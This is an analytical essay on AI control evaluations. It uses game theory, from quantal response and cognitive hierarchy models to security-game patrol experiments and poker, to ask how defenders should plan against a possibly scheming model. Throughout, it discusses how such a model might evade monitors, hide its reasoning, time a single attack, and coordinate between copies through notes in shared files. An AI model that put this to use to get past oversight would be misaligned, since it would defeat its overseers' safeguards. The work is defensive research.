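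The human stand-in was a stronger opponent than the model in several respects. A person can plan an attack in their head, while today's most advanced models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in ordinary language, which a monitor can read. METR considered it impossible for the most capable model at any of the four companies in its wider risk assessment to carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. It also found agents markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Wiblin (2026), in a video about the exercise, reports that the researcher found frontier models "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

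In other respects a person is a weaker opponent than a model. METR found that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check, and it counts finding vulnerabilities among such tasks. One person can examine only a limited amount of code in three weeks, and this exercise covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. A model that can search quickly and without fatigue might find a vulnerability in code that the researcher never reached. Later in 2026 METR reported a second three-week exercise, at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities.

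The exercise at Anthropic showed that a determined opponent could get past those monitors, whatever weaknesses current models have. METR's conclusion about current models is less certain because it is a judgement about what would have happened under different monitoring. Nobody measured how often monitors would catch a stand-in whose reasoning they could read. The conclusion also depends on models continuing to need written reasoning, and on their weaknesses being real rather than the result of a failure to elicit their full abilities.

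An evaluator could make the human stand-in more like the model by requiring all planning to be written in a file that the monitor reads, although the person could still leave out the most incriminating thoughts. To get closer to the worst case, the evaluator could instead let the person think privately and direct many copies of the model. That team would combine human cunning with the model's speed, and its attacks might be well beyond what the model could manage alone.

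## What kinds of opponent lie between blind chance and perfect play?

The METR researcher who played a misaligned model at Anthropic was stronger than current models in some ways and weaker in others. An evaluator who wants an opponent closer to the real model needs a way to describe a player who is neither perfect nor random. Economists have developed several, mainly to explain why people in experiments depart from the predictions of game theory. A defender can use one of these descriptions to calculate how much it would gain by expecting mistakes, and how much it would lose if the opponent did not make them.

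### One guard and two vaults

A small game makes the models easy to compare. One guard watches two vaults, a large one holding 10 units and a small one holding 4. The guard spends a share c of the night at the large vault and the rest at the small one, moving between them at random. The opponent knows c but not where the guard is at any moment, and makes one attempt on one vault. It gets nothing if the guard is there and everything in the vault if not. Its expected gain, which is also the guard's expected loss, is

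- 10(1 − c) at the large vault,
- 4c at the small vault, which is unwatched whenever the guard is at the large one.

Under maximin, the guard makes these two figures equal. Setting 10(1 − c) = 4c gives c = 10/14, or about 0.714, and a loss of 2.857 at either vault. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) studies a similar game, in which a defender divides a budget between two sites and the attacker sees the division. That defender also does best to equalise the two expected losses if the budget allows.

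At c = 0.714 the guard gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes. To gain from them, the guard has to move c away from 0.714, which would let a perfect opponent take more than 2.857.

The trade-off is largest when the opponent plays by blind chance, tossing a coin to choose a vault. The guard then loses ½ × 10(1 − c) + ½ × 4c = 5 − 3c on average, so the guard does best to stay at the large vault all night, which reduces the average loss to 2. A perfect opponent would respond to that plan by going to the small vault and taking 4.

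### Opponents that make mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought into game theory a statistical model of choice that allows for error. In a quantal response, a player chooses better options more often, but not always. The usual version is the logit, in which a player whose options have expected payoffs u₁, u₂ and so on chooses option i with probability

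P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ).

The number λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0, every option is equally likely, which is blind chance. As λ grows without limit, the player almost always picks the option with the highest payoff, which is a best response. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) emphasise in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that, between these extremes, the more a mistake reduces the player's payoff, the less often the player makes it.

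With two options, only the difference in payoff matters. If one vault offers d units more than the other, the odds that the opponent chooses it are exp(λd) to 1. For a difference of 4 units, λ = 0.1 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, so the opponent picks the better vault 60 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.5 the odds are 7.4 to 1, and the opponent picks it 88 per cent of the time.

In McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium, every player makes such errors while correctly anticipating everyone else's. In the vault game, only the opponent makes errors when responding to the value of c that the guard has committed to. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses the model in this way for a defender who moves first.

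Against an opponent with λ = 0.1, the guard should again stay at the large vault all night. The opponent still tries the large vault 40.1 per cent of the time and gets nothing. It tries the small one 59.9 per cent of the time and takes 4, so the expected loss is 0.599 × 4 ≈ 2.395, which is 16 per cent less than the maximin loss. A perfect opponent facing the same guard would take 4, which is 40 per cent more than the maximin loss.

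If λ = 0.5, the best value of c is about 0.778. The large vault is then worth an expected 10 × 0.222 = 2.22 to the opponent, and the small one 4 × 0.778 = 3.11. The difference of 0.885 makes the odds in favour of the small vault exp(0.5 × 0.885), or 1.56 to 1, so the opponent chooses it 60.9 per cent of the time. The expected loss is 0.391 × 2.22 + 0.609 × 3.11 = 2.764, only 3 per cent below the maximin loss. A perfect opponent would take 3.11, which is 9 per cent above the maximin loss.

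| λ | Best c | Loss to this opponent | Loss to a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind chance) | 1 | 2.000 | 4.000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.395 | 4.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.872 | 2.624 | 3.489 |
| 0.5 | 0.778 | 2.764 | 3.110 |
| 0.76 | 0.756 | 2.796 | 3.024 |
| No limit (best response) | 0.714 | 2.857 | 2.857 |

A short calculation gives the best c for any λ. Let p be the probability that the opponent tries the large vault, and let x = λ(10 − 14c), the difference between the two payoffs multiplied by λ. The guard's expected loss is then

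2.857 + (1/λ) × x(p − 2/7), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The term x(p − 2/7) is smallest at x = −0.443, whatever λ is, and its value there is −0.047. The guard therefore saves 0.047/λ compared with maximin, while a perfect opponent would take an extra 0.126/λ. Both figures shrink as the opponent becomes more precise, but the extra loss at risk always remains about 2.7 times the saving. (Below λ = 0.11 the formula would put c above 1, so the guard simply stays at the large vault.)

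This approach can do worse than maximin even when the opponent is far from perfect. A guard who expects λ = 0.1 and never leaves the large vault would lose 3.52 to an opponent with λ = 0.5, 23 per cent more than under maximin. The plan is worse than maximin against any opponent with λ above 0.23.

Experiments with people suggest which values of λ are realistic. Wu and colleagues cite estimates of 7.6 from one group of studies and 4 to 16 from another, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. The vaults' payoffs run up to 10, so the equivalent figures are 0.76 and 0.4 to 1.6. An opponent with λ = 0.1 is much more erratic than the people in those studies. At λ = 0.76 the guard would save only 2 per cent by expecting errors, and would lose an extra 6 per cent if the opponent were perfect. A guard protecting these two vaults against people would therefore gain little from the logit model, though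 it could be more useful for other targets.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, raise a more basic objection: without further restrictions, they prove, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game of this general kind, so no observation could refute it. Goeree and colleagues reply that the proof depends on letting errors differ in distribution between options or be correlated. Researchers normally assume that errors are independent and identically distributed, in which case a player with two options must choose the better one at least half the time. An opponent that chose the worse vault on 60 per cent of nights would therefore contradict the logit model at every λ.

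The reply keeps the model viable as a theory, but a defender also needs to know λ in advance. Goeree and colleagues show that the model with λ = 0.4 comes close to the results of two experiments with different games. In one, players chose a particular option 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent predicted by the model and 25 per cent under perfect play. But the researchers warn that a value that works in one experiment may not work in another with different people and payments.

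Observed choices alone do not identify λ either. They depend on λ multiplied by the difference in payoffs, so an erratic opponent with strong preferences can choose the same way as a precise one with weak preferences. If an opponent picks the small vault 60 per cent of the time, it could have λ = 0.1 and value the small vault 4 units more, or λ = 0.4 and value it 1 unit more. Wu and colleagues treat λ as known and use the opponent's mistakes to work out what it wants. Someone testing a model that might be scheming may not know either λ or what the model wants.

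### Opponents that look a few steps ahead

So far, the opponent has known the guard's value of c. An opponent that doesn't know it has to guess how the guard thinks, which limits it in a different way.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied how far people carry this kind of reasoning. Each person in a group of 15 to 18 chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the average won 20 German marks. In some sessions the fraction was two-thirds. A player who expects the others to average 50 should then choose about 33, and one who expects everyone else to reason that far should choose about 22. Each further step of reasoning lowers the choice, and in equilibrium everyone chooses 0.

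Nobody chose 0 in the first round when the fraction was one-half or two-thirds. Almost half the choices were close to what one or two steps of this reasoning would produce, and only 6 to 10 per cent reflected three steps or more. Players chose lower numbers over the four rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning, counted from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. Nagel concluded that players were adjusting to experience rather than learning to reason further ahead.

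Level-k models generalize this pattern. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, usually at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Stahl and Wilson (1995) tested a richer family in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, using games with three options for each player. Their five limited types differ in what they believe about other players and in how well they find the best option given those beliefs.

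In the vault game, a level-1 opponent expects the guard to divide the night equally between the vaults. It chooses the large vault, which would then yield an expected 5 units, compared with 2 from the small one. A level-2 opponent chooses the small vault because it expects a level-1 guard, who assumes the thief is random and therefore watches the large vault. Level 3 also chooses the small vault, levels 4 and 5 choose the large one, and the choices continue to alternate in pairs. A guard certain of facing level 2 would watch only the small vault. This guard would lose nothing to a level-2 opponent, but would lose all 10 units in the large vault to a level-1 or level-4 opponent.

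Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, avoid such sharp reversals in some games by changing what players believe. A player who thinks k steps ahead expects to meet a mixture of everyone who thinks fewer steps, in roughly the right proportions, but does not consider that others may think as far or further. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so a single number, the average τ, describes the whole population. The share of players who take k steps is

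f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Camerer and colleagues made 60 estimates of τ from a range of games. The median was 1.55, and the middle half ran from 0.98 to 2.21. The researchers suggest using 1.5 for new games. At that value, 22 per cent of players choose at random, 33 per cent think one step ahead, 25 per cent two steps, 13 per cent three steps, and 7 per cent more than three.

With these shares, an opponent that thinks two steps ahead in the vault game expects 40 per cent of guards to choose at random and 60 per cent to watch the large vault. It therefore expects the large vault to be watched 80 per cent of the time, which gives an average return of 2 from the large vault and 3.2 from the small one. It goes to the small vault, as does every opponent that thinks further ahead. Across the population, 45 per cent of attempts are on the large vault and 55 per cent on the small one. A guard who knew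 this would stay at the large vault and lose 0.554 × 4 = 2.21 on average, 22 per cent less than under maximin. But this improvement depends on opponents not discovering the guard's schedule. An opponent that knows c can compare 10(1 − c) for the large vault with 4c for the small one, without any theory of how the guard thinks.

The average number of steps, τ, varies considerably between groups. In contests like Nagel's, Camerer and colleagues estimated τ at 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version, paying players $4 a round instead of $1 roughly doubled the estimate. In some games, asking players to state what they expected others to do also increased it. These results suggest that τ depends partly on circumstances and effort, so an evaluator could easily get a different figure after changing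 the instructions or the stakes.

The model also fails outright in three of the games that Stahl and Wilson used, where many people chose the equilibrium option even though no number of steps leads to it. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) report in their survey of the field, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, that most people's behaviour fits between one and three steps, but they call for more work on whether estimates carry over from one type of game to another. They also limit their main claim to first responses to unfamiliar games. People who play similar games many times tend to approach equilibrium, and an opponent with many chances to practise might do the same.

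All these estimates are for people. Camerer and colleagues suspect that limited working memory is one reason why few people think many steps ahead. That doesn't help much in predicting how many steps ahead a language model would think, because the model can write down each step before taking the next.

### Allowing for a perfect opponent

The guard does not have to choose between trusting an estimate of the opponent's errors and ignoring it. Let ε be the probability that the opponent is perfect. Otherwise it is the erratic opponent with λ = 0.1. If L(c) is the expected loss to the erratic opponent, then for c between 0.714 and 1 the guard's overall expected loss is

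(1 − ε) × L(c) + ε × 4c.

The guard minimises this sum. The best plan is still to stay at the large vault all night when ε is small, maximin when ε is large, and a compromise between the two for values in between.

| Probability ε of a perfect opponent | Best c | Loss to the erratic opponent | Loss to the perfect opponent | Overall expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.395 | 4.000 | 2.395 |
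| 5% | 1 | 2.395 | 4.000 | 2.475 |
| 10% | 0.981 | 2.402 | 3.925 | 2.554 |
| 20% | 0.921 | 2.445 | 3.685 | 2.693 |
| 30% | 0.846 | 2.546 | 3.385 | 2.798 |
| 43% or more | 0.714 | 2.857 | 2.857 | 2.857 |

To find the upper threshold, suppose the guard starts at c = 0.714 and spends another 0.01 of the night at the large vault. The two vaults are equally attractive at the starting point, so the erratic opponent picks each half the time. Against that opponent, the change lowers the expected loss at the large vault by ½ × 10 × 0.01 and raises it at the small one by ½ × 4 × 0.01, a net saving of 0.03. A perfect opponent would switch to the small vault and take an extra 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The change is therefore worth making only if 0.03(1 − ε) is greater than 0.04ε, which requires ε to be below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

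The lower threshold comes from the same comparison at c = 1. If the guard gives 0.01 of the night back to the small vault, a perfect opponent takes 0.04 less. If the erratic opponent's choices stayed the same, the loss to it would rise by 0.401 × 10 × 0.01 − 0.599 × 4 × 0.01, or 0.0162. But that opponent also shifts slightly towards the large vault, where it gains almost nothing, and this reduces the loss by 0.0135, leaving a net increase of 0.0027. The guard should therefore begin to compromise when 0.04ε exceeds 0.0027(1 − ε), which happens at an ε of about 6 per cent.

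Only the lower threshold depends on λ. With λ = 0.5, even a small chance of a perfect opponent moves c slightly towards 0.714, but maximin still becomes the best plan when that chance reaches 43 per cent. Under the logit model, the upper threshold is the difference between the targets' values divided by their sum, here (10 − 4)/(10 + 4). The guard should therefore use maximin once ε reaches about 5 per cent if the vaults hold 10 and 9, or 82 per cent if they hold 10 and 1. This means a defender can sometimes plan for the worst case without estimating the opponent's precision, most easily when the targets are nearly equal in value.

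A guard choosing only between the two extreme plans would switch from staying at the large vault to maximin at an ε of about 29 per cent, where 4ε + 2.395(1 − ε) equals 2.857. The compromise is better than both extremes when ε is between 6 and 43 per cent. At 20 per cent, its overall expected loss is 2.693, compared with 2.716 for staying at the large vault and 2.857 for maximin. Compared with staying at the large vault, the compromise changes the loss against modelled behaviour only slightly, but it reduces the loss to a perfect opponent from 4 to 3.685.

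The guard can use the same calculation without believing that the alternative to the erratic opponent is a perfect one. Statisticians who study robust Bayesian methods begin with a model they consider reasonable, P, and allow that with probability ε it is wrong in some unknown way. They consider every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where Q can be anything. This is called an ε-contamination model. Whatever Q is, the most it can cost the guard is the larger of 10(1 − c) and 4c, which is exactly what a perfect opponent would take. A guard who minimises the worst expected loss over all these distributions therefore chooses the same c as in the table. This is also a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a specific answer to the question of which probabilities belong in the set.

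The two interpretations differ when the opponent's goals are not the exact reverse of the defender's. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an opponent chooses between an option worth 0.9 to it and one worth 1. A perfectly rational opponent always takes the second, which gives the defender 1.1 under policy B and 0.9 under policy A. If the opponent takes the first, the defender gets −99 under B and 100 under A. An opponent with λ = 7.6 would take the first option 32 per cent of the time, giving the defender an average of about −31 under B and 32 under A. Policy B is therefore the best choice against a perfectly rational opponent but does very badly against one that makes ordinary mistakes. Maximin selects A, because its worst outcome is 0.9, compared with −99 for B. When a model has unusual goals, the opponent that does the most harm may not be the one that pursues its own goals best.

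### Limits that these models omit

The logit model describes noisy choice, and level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe shallow foresight. Researchers have also proposed other limits. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) compares three models of limited attackers. Żychowski and Mańdziuk report that there is no consensus on which model best reflects human behaviour, and add that defenders usually have little idea which one fits the people they face.

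The choice of model can matter more than how weak the opponent is. In one of the three models, anchoring, people see probabilities as more equal than they are. If the opponent sees every probability as halfway between its true value and an even split, a guard who is at the large vault 92 per cent of the time will seem to be there 71 per cent of the time. The large vault then appears to offer 2.9 and the small one 2.84, so the opponent chooses the large one and gains only 0.8 on average. But a guard who expects the logit opponent with λ = 0.1 does best never to leave the large vault. An anchored opponent would see that guard as being there 75 per cent of the time, go to the small vault and take 4, as much as a perfect opponent would take from the same guard.

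Missing knowledge is harder to represent. Crawford and colleagues assume that players have accurate models of the game, so each knows which vaults exist and what they hold. An opponent that has never heard of the small vault will always go to the large one, and a guard who stays there will lose nothing. No value of λ produces this behaviour, because at c = 1 the large vault is the worse option and a logit opponent would choose it less than half the time. The ignorance may also go unnoticed. If the guard divided the night equally, the large vault would be the better target, and this opponent would appear to play perfectly. It could lose this weakness as soon as it read a document that mentioned the small vault.

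Players who each choose well can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies of a model must choose the same vault to empty it. At c = 0.714 the vaults are equally attractive, so neither choice is a mistake. If the copies cannot communicate and each chooses at random, they meet half the time, and the guard's expected loss falls from 2.857 to 1.43. If both follow the same habit, such as trying the large vault first, they always meet. Even with an estimate of each copy's precision, the guard would not know which case to expect.

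The effect of poor execution on the defence depends on where the opponent is weak. An opponent that fails to open either vault half the time halves the guard's loss but leaves the maximin plan at 0.714. If it fails half the time at the large vault only, that vault is effectively worth 5. Equalising 5(1 − c) and 4c gives c = 0.556, so the guard should spend more time at the small vault. Against the erratic opponent, the guard should instead spend more time at the large one. A guard who knows only that the opponent is weak therefore cannot tell which vault needs more time.

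## Have defenders gained by modelling limited opponents?

Several security agencies have used game theory to schedule patrols since 2007, and researchers have run thousands of paid games to compare assumptions about attackers. Most of this work uses Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a randomised patrol schedule and an attacker who may know the odds then responds.

In the simple game with one guard and two vaults, the thief's gain equalled the guard's loss. That is usually not true of security games, and the attacker's mistakes can then hurt the defender, as in the example from Wu and colleagues. Suppose a thief values the contents of the large vault at 6 and those of the small one at 4. The owner has insured the large vault and would lose only 1 if the thief emptied it, but would lose 10 at the small one. If the guard spends a share c of the night at the large vault,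 the thief expects to gain 6(1 − c) there or 4c at the small one, and the owner expects to lose 1 − c or 10c respectively.

An owner who is sure that the thief is perfectly rational can use the large vault as bait. The thief does at least as well there as at the small vault as long as c is no more than 0.6, and the owner's loss there falls as c rises. At c = 0.6 the owner expects to lose 0.4 if the thief picks the large vault. But the two vaults are then equally attractive to the thief, and if it picks the small one the owner expects to lose 6.

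Researchers have proposed several ways to guard against such mistakes. COBRA assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose value to it is within ε of the best, and minimises the defender's largest loss across those choices. MATCH limits the defender's extra loss from a mistake to β times the attacker's own loss from it. BRQR assumes that the attacker makes logit errors. The last column below gives the owner's average loss to a thief who makes such errors with λ = 0.76.

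| Plan | Time at large vault | Loss if thief picks large | Loss if thief picks small | Average loss to erratic thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational thief | 0.60 | 0.40 | 6.00 | 3.20 |
| COBRA, ε = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.93 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.98 |
| BRQR, λ = 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 2.10 | 0.85 |
| Maximin | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The plan designed for a perfectly rational thief does worst by far. Most of the experiments test whether a model of limited attackers can beat that plan, so a win does not always show that the model beats worst-case planning.

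### Pirates, gates and paid attackers

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested COBRA on 218 people who played 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each player chose one door to rob. Players saw the rewards and penalties for both sides. Depending on the game, they had watched the pirates for 0, 5 or 20 rounds, or had seen the exact odds of finding a pirate at each door. In the main experiments, they started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents for each point.

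The full version of COBRA also assumes that attackers anchor, meaning that they see the odds as more even than they are. In one of the four sets of payoffs, when players knew the exact odds, a version of COBRA scored an average of −0.33 for the defender, compared with −2.19 for the method that assumes a perfectly rational attacker. Only 12.5 per cent of players chose the door that this method predicted, the same share as would be expected if they had picked among the eight doors at random.

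COBRA also beat maximin here. Its plan scored −0.30 at five of the doors, and 95 per cent of players chose one of those, while the maximin plan scored −1.63 at six doors and −1 at the other two. But COBRA gave up maximin's protection against the worst case. Its plan would have scored −5 against anyone who chose door 1 and −3.32 against anyone who chose door 8.

The results varied with the payoffs. In another set of payoffs, when players again knew the exact odds, the method for a perfectly rational attacker did significantly better than every version of COBRA first tested. The researchers then tested a different anchoring setting on 40 new players, and COBRA scored −1.35 against the other method's −1.5. In the set where the two sides' interests were exactly opposed, COBRA without anchoring gave the same plan as maximin, and adding anchoring made the results worse when players had seen 20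 rounds or knew the odds. Anchoring helped most when players had seen no rounds, raising the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.70 in one set of payoffs.

The version that scored −0.33 assumed substantial anchoring, even though its players had been shown the exact odds. The researchers had expected an anchoring setting of zero to work best. They suggest that people struggle to reason about complicated schedules, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

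Yang and colleagues (2011) then introduced BRQR, estimating λ at 0.76, and found that it outperformed COBRA in a similar game. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) compared BRQR with MATCH in 104 sets of payoffs, where earlier studies had used at most ten. The 363 participants, recruited online, played 8,823 games. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of the 100 new sets of payoffs and BRQR in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52.

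BRQR did badly partly because its model predicted attackers' choices poorly. The observed choices differed significantly from the predicted ones in 83 of the 100 sets. The researchers then re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the sets that MATCH had won, and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. With these values, BRQR still lost 8 of the sets and won none. Because all 15 were earlier wins for MATCH, this result does not show how BRQR would perform with better estimates across all the payoffs. It does support the warning from Goeree and colleagues about carrying a value of λ from one game to another.

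Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random errors but changed what attackers were trying to maximise. They replaced expected payoff with a simple weighted sum:

−9.85 × (chance of meeting a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty),

where penalties are negative numbers. Under this formula, raising the chance of meeting a guard at one gate by 10 percentage points has the same effect as cutting the reward there by 2.7 points. Multiplying probabilities by payoffs would be more rational, but the sum predicted people better. Its predictions were consistent with the observed choices in 51 per cent of 100 test sets, compared with 8 per cent for the older model.

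The researchers built a defence on this formula, SU-BRQR, and tested it with 547 people in 11,102 games. The table counts statistically significant wins.

| Comparison | Attackers | First method better | No clear difference | Second method better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH v. BRQR | Online workers, 8 gates | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SU-BRQR v. MATCH | Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SU-BRQR v. MATCH | Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
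| SU-BRQR v. MATCH | Online workers, 24 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR v. MATCH, after refitting | Online workers, 24 gates | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Many of the wins were small. Against online workers at eight gates, SU-BRQR had the higher average in 16 of 22 sets, but in half of those it led by at most 0.4 points, with rewards and penalties of up to 10 points.

SU-BRQR's advantage over MATCH also shrank when Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same formula for attackers' preferences and used their model to choose β. SU-BRQR then won 5 sets and lost 3, with no clear difference in the other 14. Most of the gain seems to have come from knowing what attackers care about. The defender lost little by limiting the damage from a wrong prediction.

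### Patrols in the real world

Los Angeles International Airport began using a system called ARMOR to schedule security staff in August 2007, and the Federal Air Marshals Service adopted a similar approach in October 2009. ARMOR's method assumed a perfectly rational attacker who had studied the schedule. That method scored −2.19 in the pirate game, and Pita, Jain and colleagues concluded that their results could improve the airport's security.

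Later systems assumed less capable opponents. The US Coast Guard randomised its patrols in Boston harbour with PROTECT, which Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) built around a quantal response attacker. In Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, PAWS planned patrols using a model of poachers' behaviour in the same family as the weighted sum.

Attacks on airports and harbours were too rare for anyone to measure success by counting them. If an airport would otherwise suffer one attack every 20 years on average, it has an 86 per cent chance of going three years without one even if the new schedule has no effect. The evidence for the Coast Guard's system therefore had to be indirect, and it included an assessment by people playing attackers. Like other forms of red-teaming, this assessment leaves doubt about whether the players found the best attack.

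Poaching leaves more evidence. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) explains that poachers attack often, usually without much surveillance, and put less effort into each attempt. Rangers can compare predictions with the snares they find. But they find snares mainly where they patrol, so a falling count could mean that poaching has declined or that poachers have moved.

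### Attackers who learn, and models that are wrong

Repeated attacks give the defender data, but they also let attackers learn. Kar and colleagues (2015) studied a poaching game played over several rounds. According to De Nittis and Trovò, players who succeeded at one kind of target tended to choose similar targets in the next round, while those who failed tended to avoid them. A model fitted to one round's choices without accounting for whether they succeeded could therefore be out of date by the next round.

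The players in Kar and colleagues' experiment chose targets with low to moderate ranger coverage and avoided the most heavily patrolled ones. But the weighted sum that the researchers fitted to these choices gave a positive weight to the chance of meeting a ranger, which implied that patrols attracted poachers. The formula had only one weight for all levels of coverage, so it could not describe people who reacted little to a modest risk but strongly to a high one. A curve that allowed for this corrected the problem.

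The early schedules had exposed players to only some combinations of animals, distance and patrols, so more observations would not necessarily have helped. Even a thousand choices among lightly guarded sites are little help in predicting how poachers respond to heavy guarding. The revised model, SHARP, estimated how appealing unseen combinations were from the most similar ones, and put less weight on past successes and failures until players had faced a wider range of combinations.

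A defender can also misjudge what the attacker wants. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the NotPetya attack of 2017. Security researchers first took NotPetya for ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and many organisations responded accordingly. But it was designed to destroy data, and the mistake delayed an effective response.

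Their method lets a defender start with several possible models, update each model's probability as alerts arrive and plan a few steps ahead. It allows for all of the models being wrong. The researchers prove that the defender's beliefs settle on the models that best fit the observations, but the best fit among wrong models may still be poor. In tests on a simulated network of 64 servers, the method outperformed Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, on several measures, including the share of attacks blocked. The researchers learned about the parts of the problem that generated data, but they still assumed the worst about the attacker's knowledge, with an attacker who could see everything the defender saw and did.

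Żychowski and Mańdziuk trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from past attacks, so they didn't have to choose a model of the attacker's limits. They used 5,000 simulated examples for each game. In the smallest games, against attackers with an anchoring bias, planning for a perfect attacker gave an average payoff of −0.470, and using the network improved it only to −0.469. Real defenders rarely have 5,000 examples, even if the method offered larger gains.

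### Lessons from poker

Designers of poker programs face a similar choice between exploiting an opponent's habits and protecting the program in case those habits change. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response, which is found by solving for an equilibrium of a modified game. In that game, the opponent follows a modelled strategy with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible.

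An example with three vaults shows the trade-off. The vaults hold 10, 8 and 6 units, and the guard can watch one at a time. Records suggest that the thief tries them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, whatever the guard does.

| Guard's time at each vault | Loss to modelled thief | Loss to perfect thief | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, 36%, 15% (maximin) | 5.11 | 5.11 | below 43% |
| 75%, 25%, 0% | 3.90 | 6.00 | 43% to 69% |
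| 100%, 0%, 0% | 3.00 | 8.00 | above 69% |

The middle plan achieves 57 per cent of the possible saving with only 31 per cent of the extra risk. Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in two-player Texas hold'em. Best responses won heavily against the programs they were designed to beat but were easy for others to exploit. The restricted responses won less against those programs but were much harder to exploit.

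Even a restricted response can do worse than maximin if the model is wrong. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) examines when a player can exploit an opponent over many rounds while still guaranteeing the average result of an equilibrium strategy. The answer depends on "gifts", mistakes that lower the opponent's average result even when the player is using an equilibrium strategy. One of the paper's methods risks only what the player has already gained in expectation from gifts. It ignores winnings from luck, because a player who risked those could fall below the guarantee.

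In the three-vault game, a thief takes 5.11 on average from a maximin guard whichever vault it picks, so the guard gains nothing from a poor choice. If there is also a fourth vault, which holds 2 units and which the guard leaves unwatched, a thief who goes there takes 3.11 less than it could have. The guard can then spend the next night entirely at the largest vault, because this risks an extra loss of at most 2.89, which is less than the 3.11 it saved.

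In experiments with a three-card version of poker, Ganzfried and Sandholm found that their more aggressive safe methods won significantly more than methods that kept to equilibrium strategies. The safe methods also did better than an unrestricted best response against strong opponents who changed their play. The guarantee holds against an opponent who makes mistakes on purpose to set a trap, because the opponent can win back no more than they lost through those mistakes.

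### From people to AI models

Defenders had data on human attackers, who mostly did not improve quickly. Nguyen and colleagues learned their first three weights from 33 people playing ten games each, and refitted them for the larger game with 388 choices. The coding company has no comparable record of its model scheming, and a careful schemer would try not to leave one.

A red team can generate thousands of attempts instead. It can also run the same model repeatedly under many safeguards, which would solve much of the problem of unseen conditions that Kar and colleagues faced. But those attempts come from a model told to attack. They would help predict a scheming model's choices only if the two models had the same weaknesses and preferred similar targets.

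The experiments also suggest that an advantage can fade quickly when the opponent changes. The intelligence experts were only slightly more precise than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77. Yet SU-BRQR's record against MATCH fell from 13 wins and 1 loss with the workers to 6 wins and 3 losses with the experts. Moving from 8 gates to 24 also lowered the record, to 8 wins and 3 losses, and the researchers needed new data to recover most of the difference. A company that replaces its model every few months may face larger changes, with no real attacks from the new model to learn from.

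Safe exploitation transfers poorly too. If a thief must try a vault every night, the guard gains whenever the thief chooses badly, and can later risk those gains. But a model that needs only one successful attack may lose almost nothing by waiting, so six months of good behaviour would give the company no gains that it could safely risk on weaker monitoring. A guarantee about average results over many rounds also offers little protection if one loss is irreversible.

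The more useful lesson for a control evaluation is that relying on a precise prediction of the attacker's behaviour is risky. If the company checked its payments code only lightly because a rational saboteur should prefer the login code, a saboteur with unexpected goals or poor judgement could do far more damage than the evaluation predicted. The experiments support using evidence about what attackers prefer while limiting the loss if that evidence is wrong.

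They help less with the company's 200 copies. *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) points out that many studies of security games assume a single attacker and ignore groups whose members might cooperate.

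## Can instances of a model act together?

The coding company's 200 copies of its model could cooperate by exchanging messages, or each copy could work out alone what the others were likely to do. Messages make agreement easy, because one copy can propose a plan and the rest need only accept it. A message could even be a note in a shared file, read by a copy that starts work a week later. But messages leave a record that a monitor might read, and the company can try to close the channels that carry them. Neither safeguard applies if the copies can agree without communicating.

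### Agreement without messages

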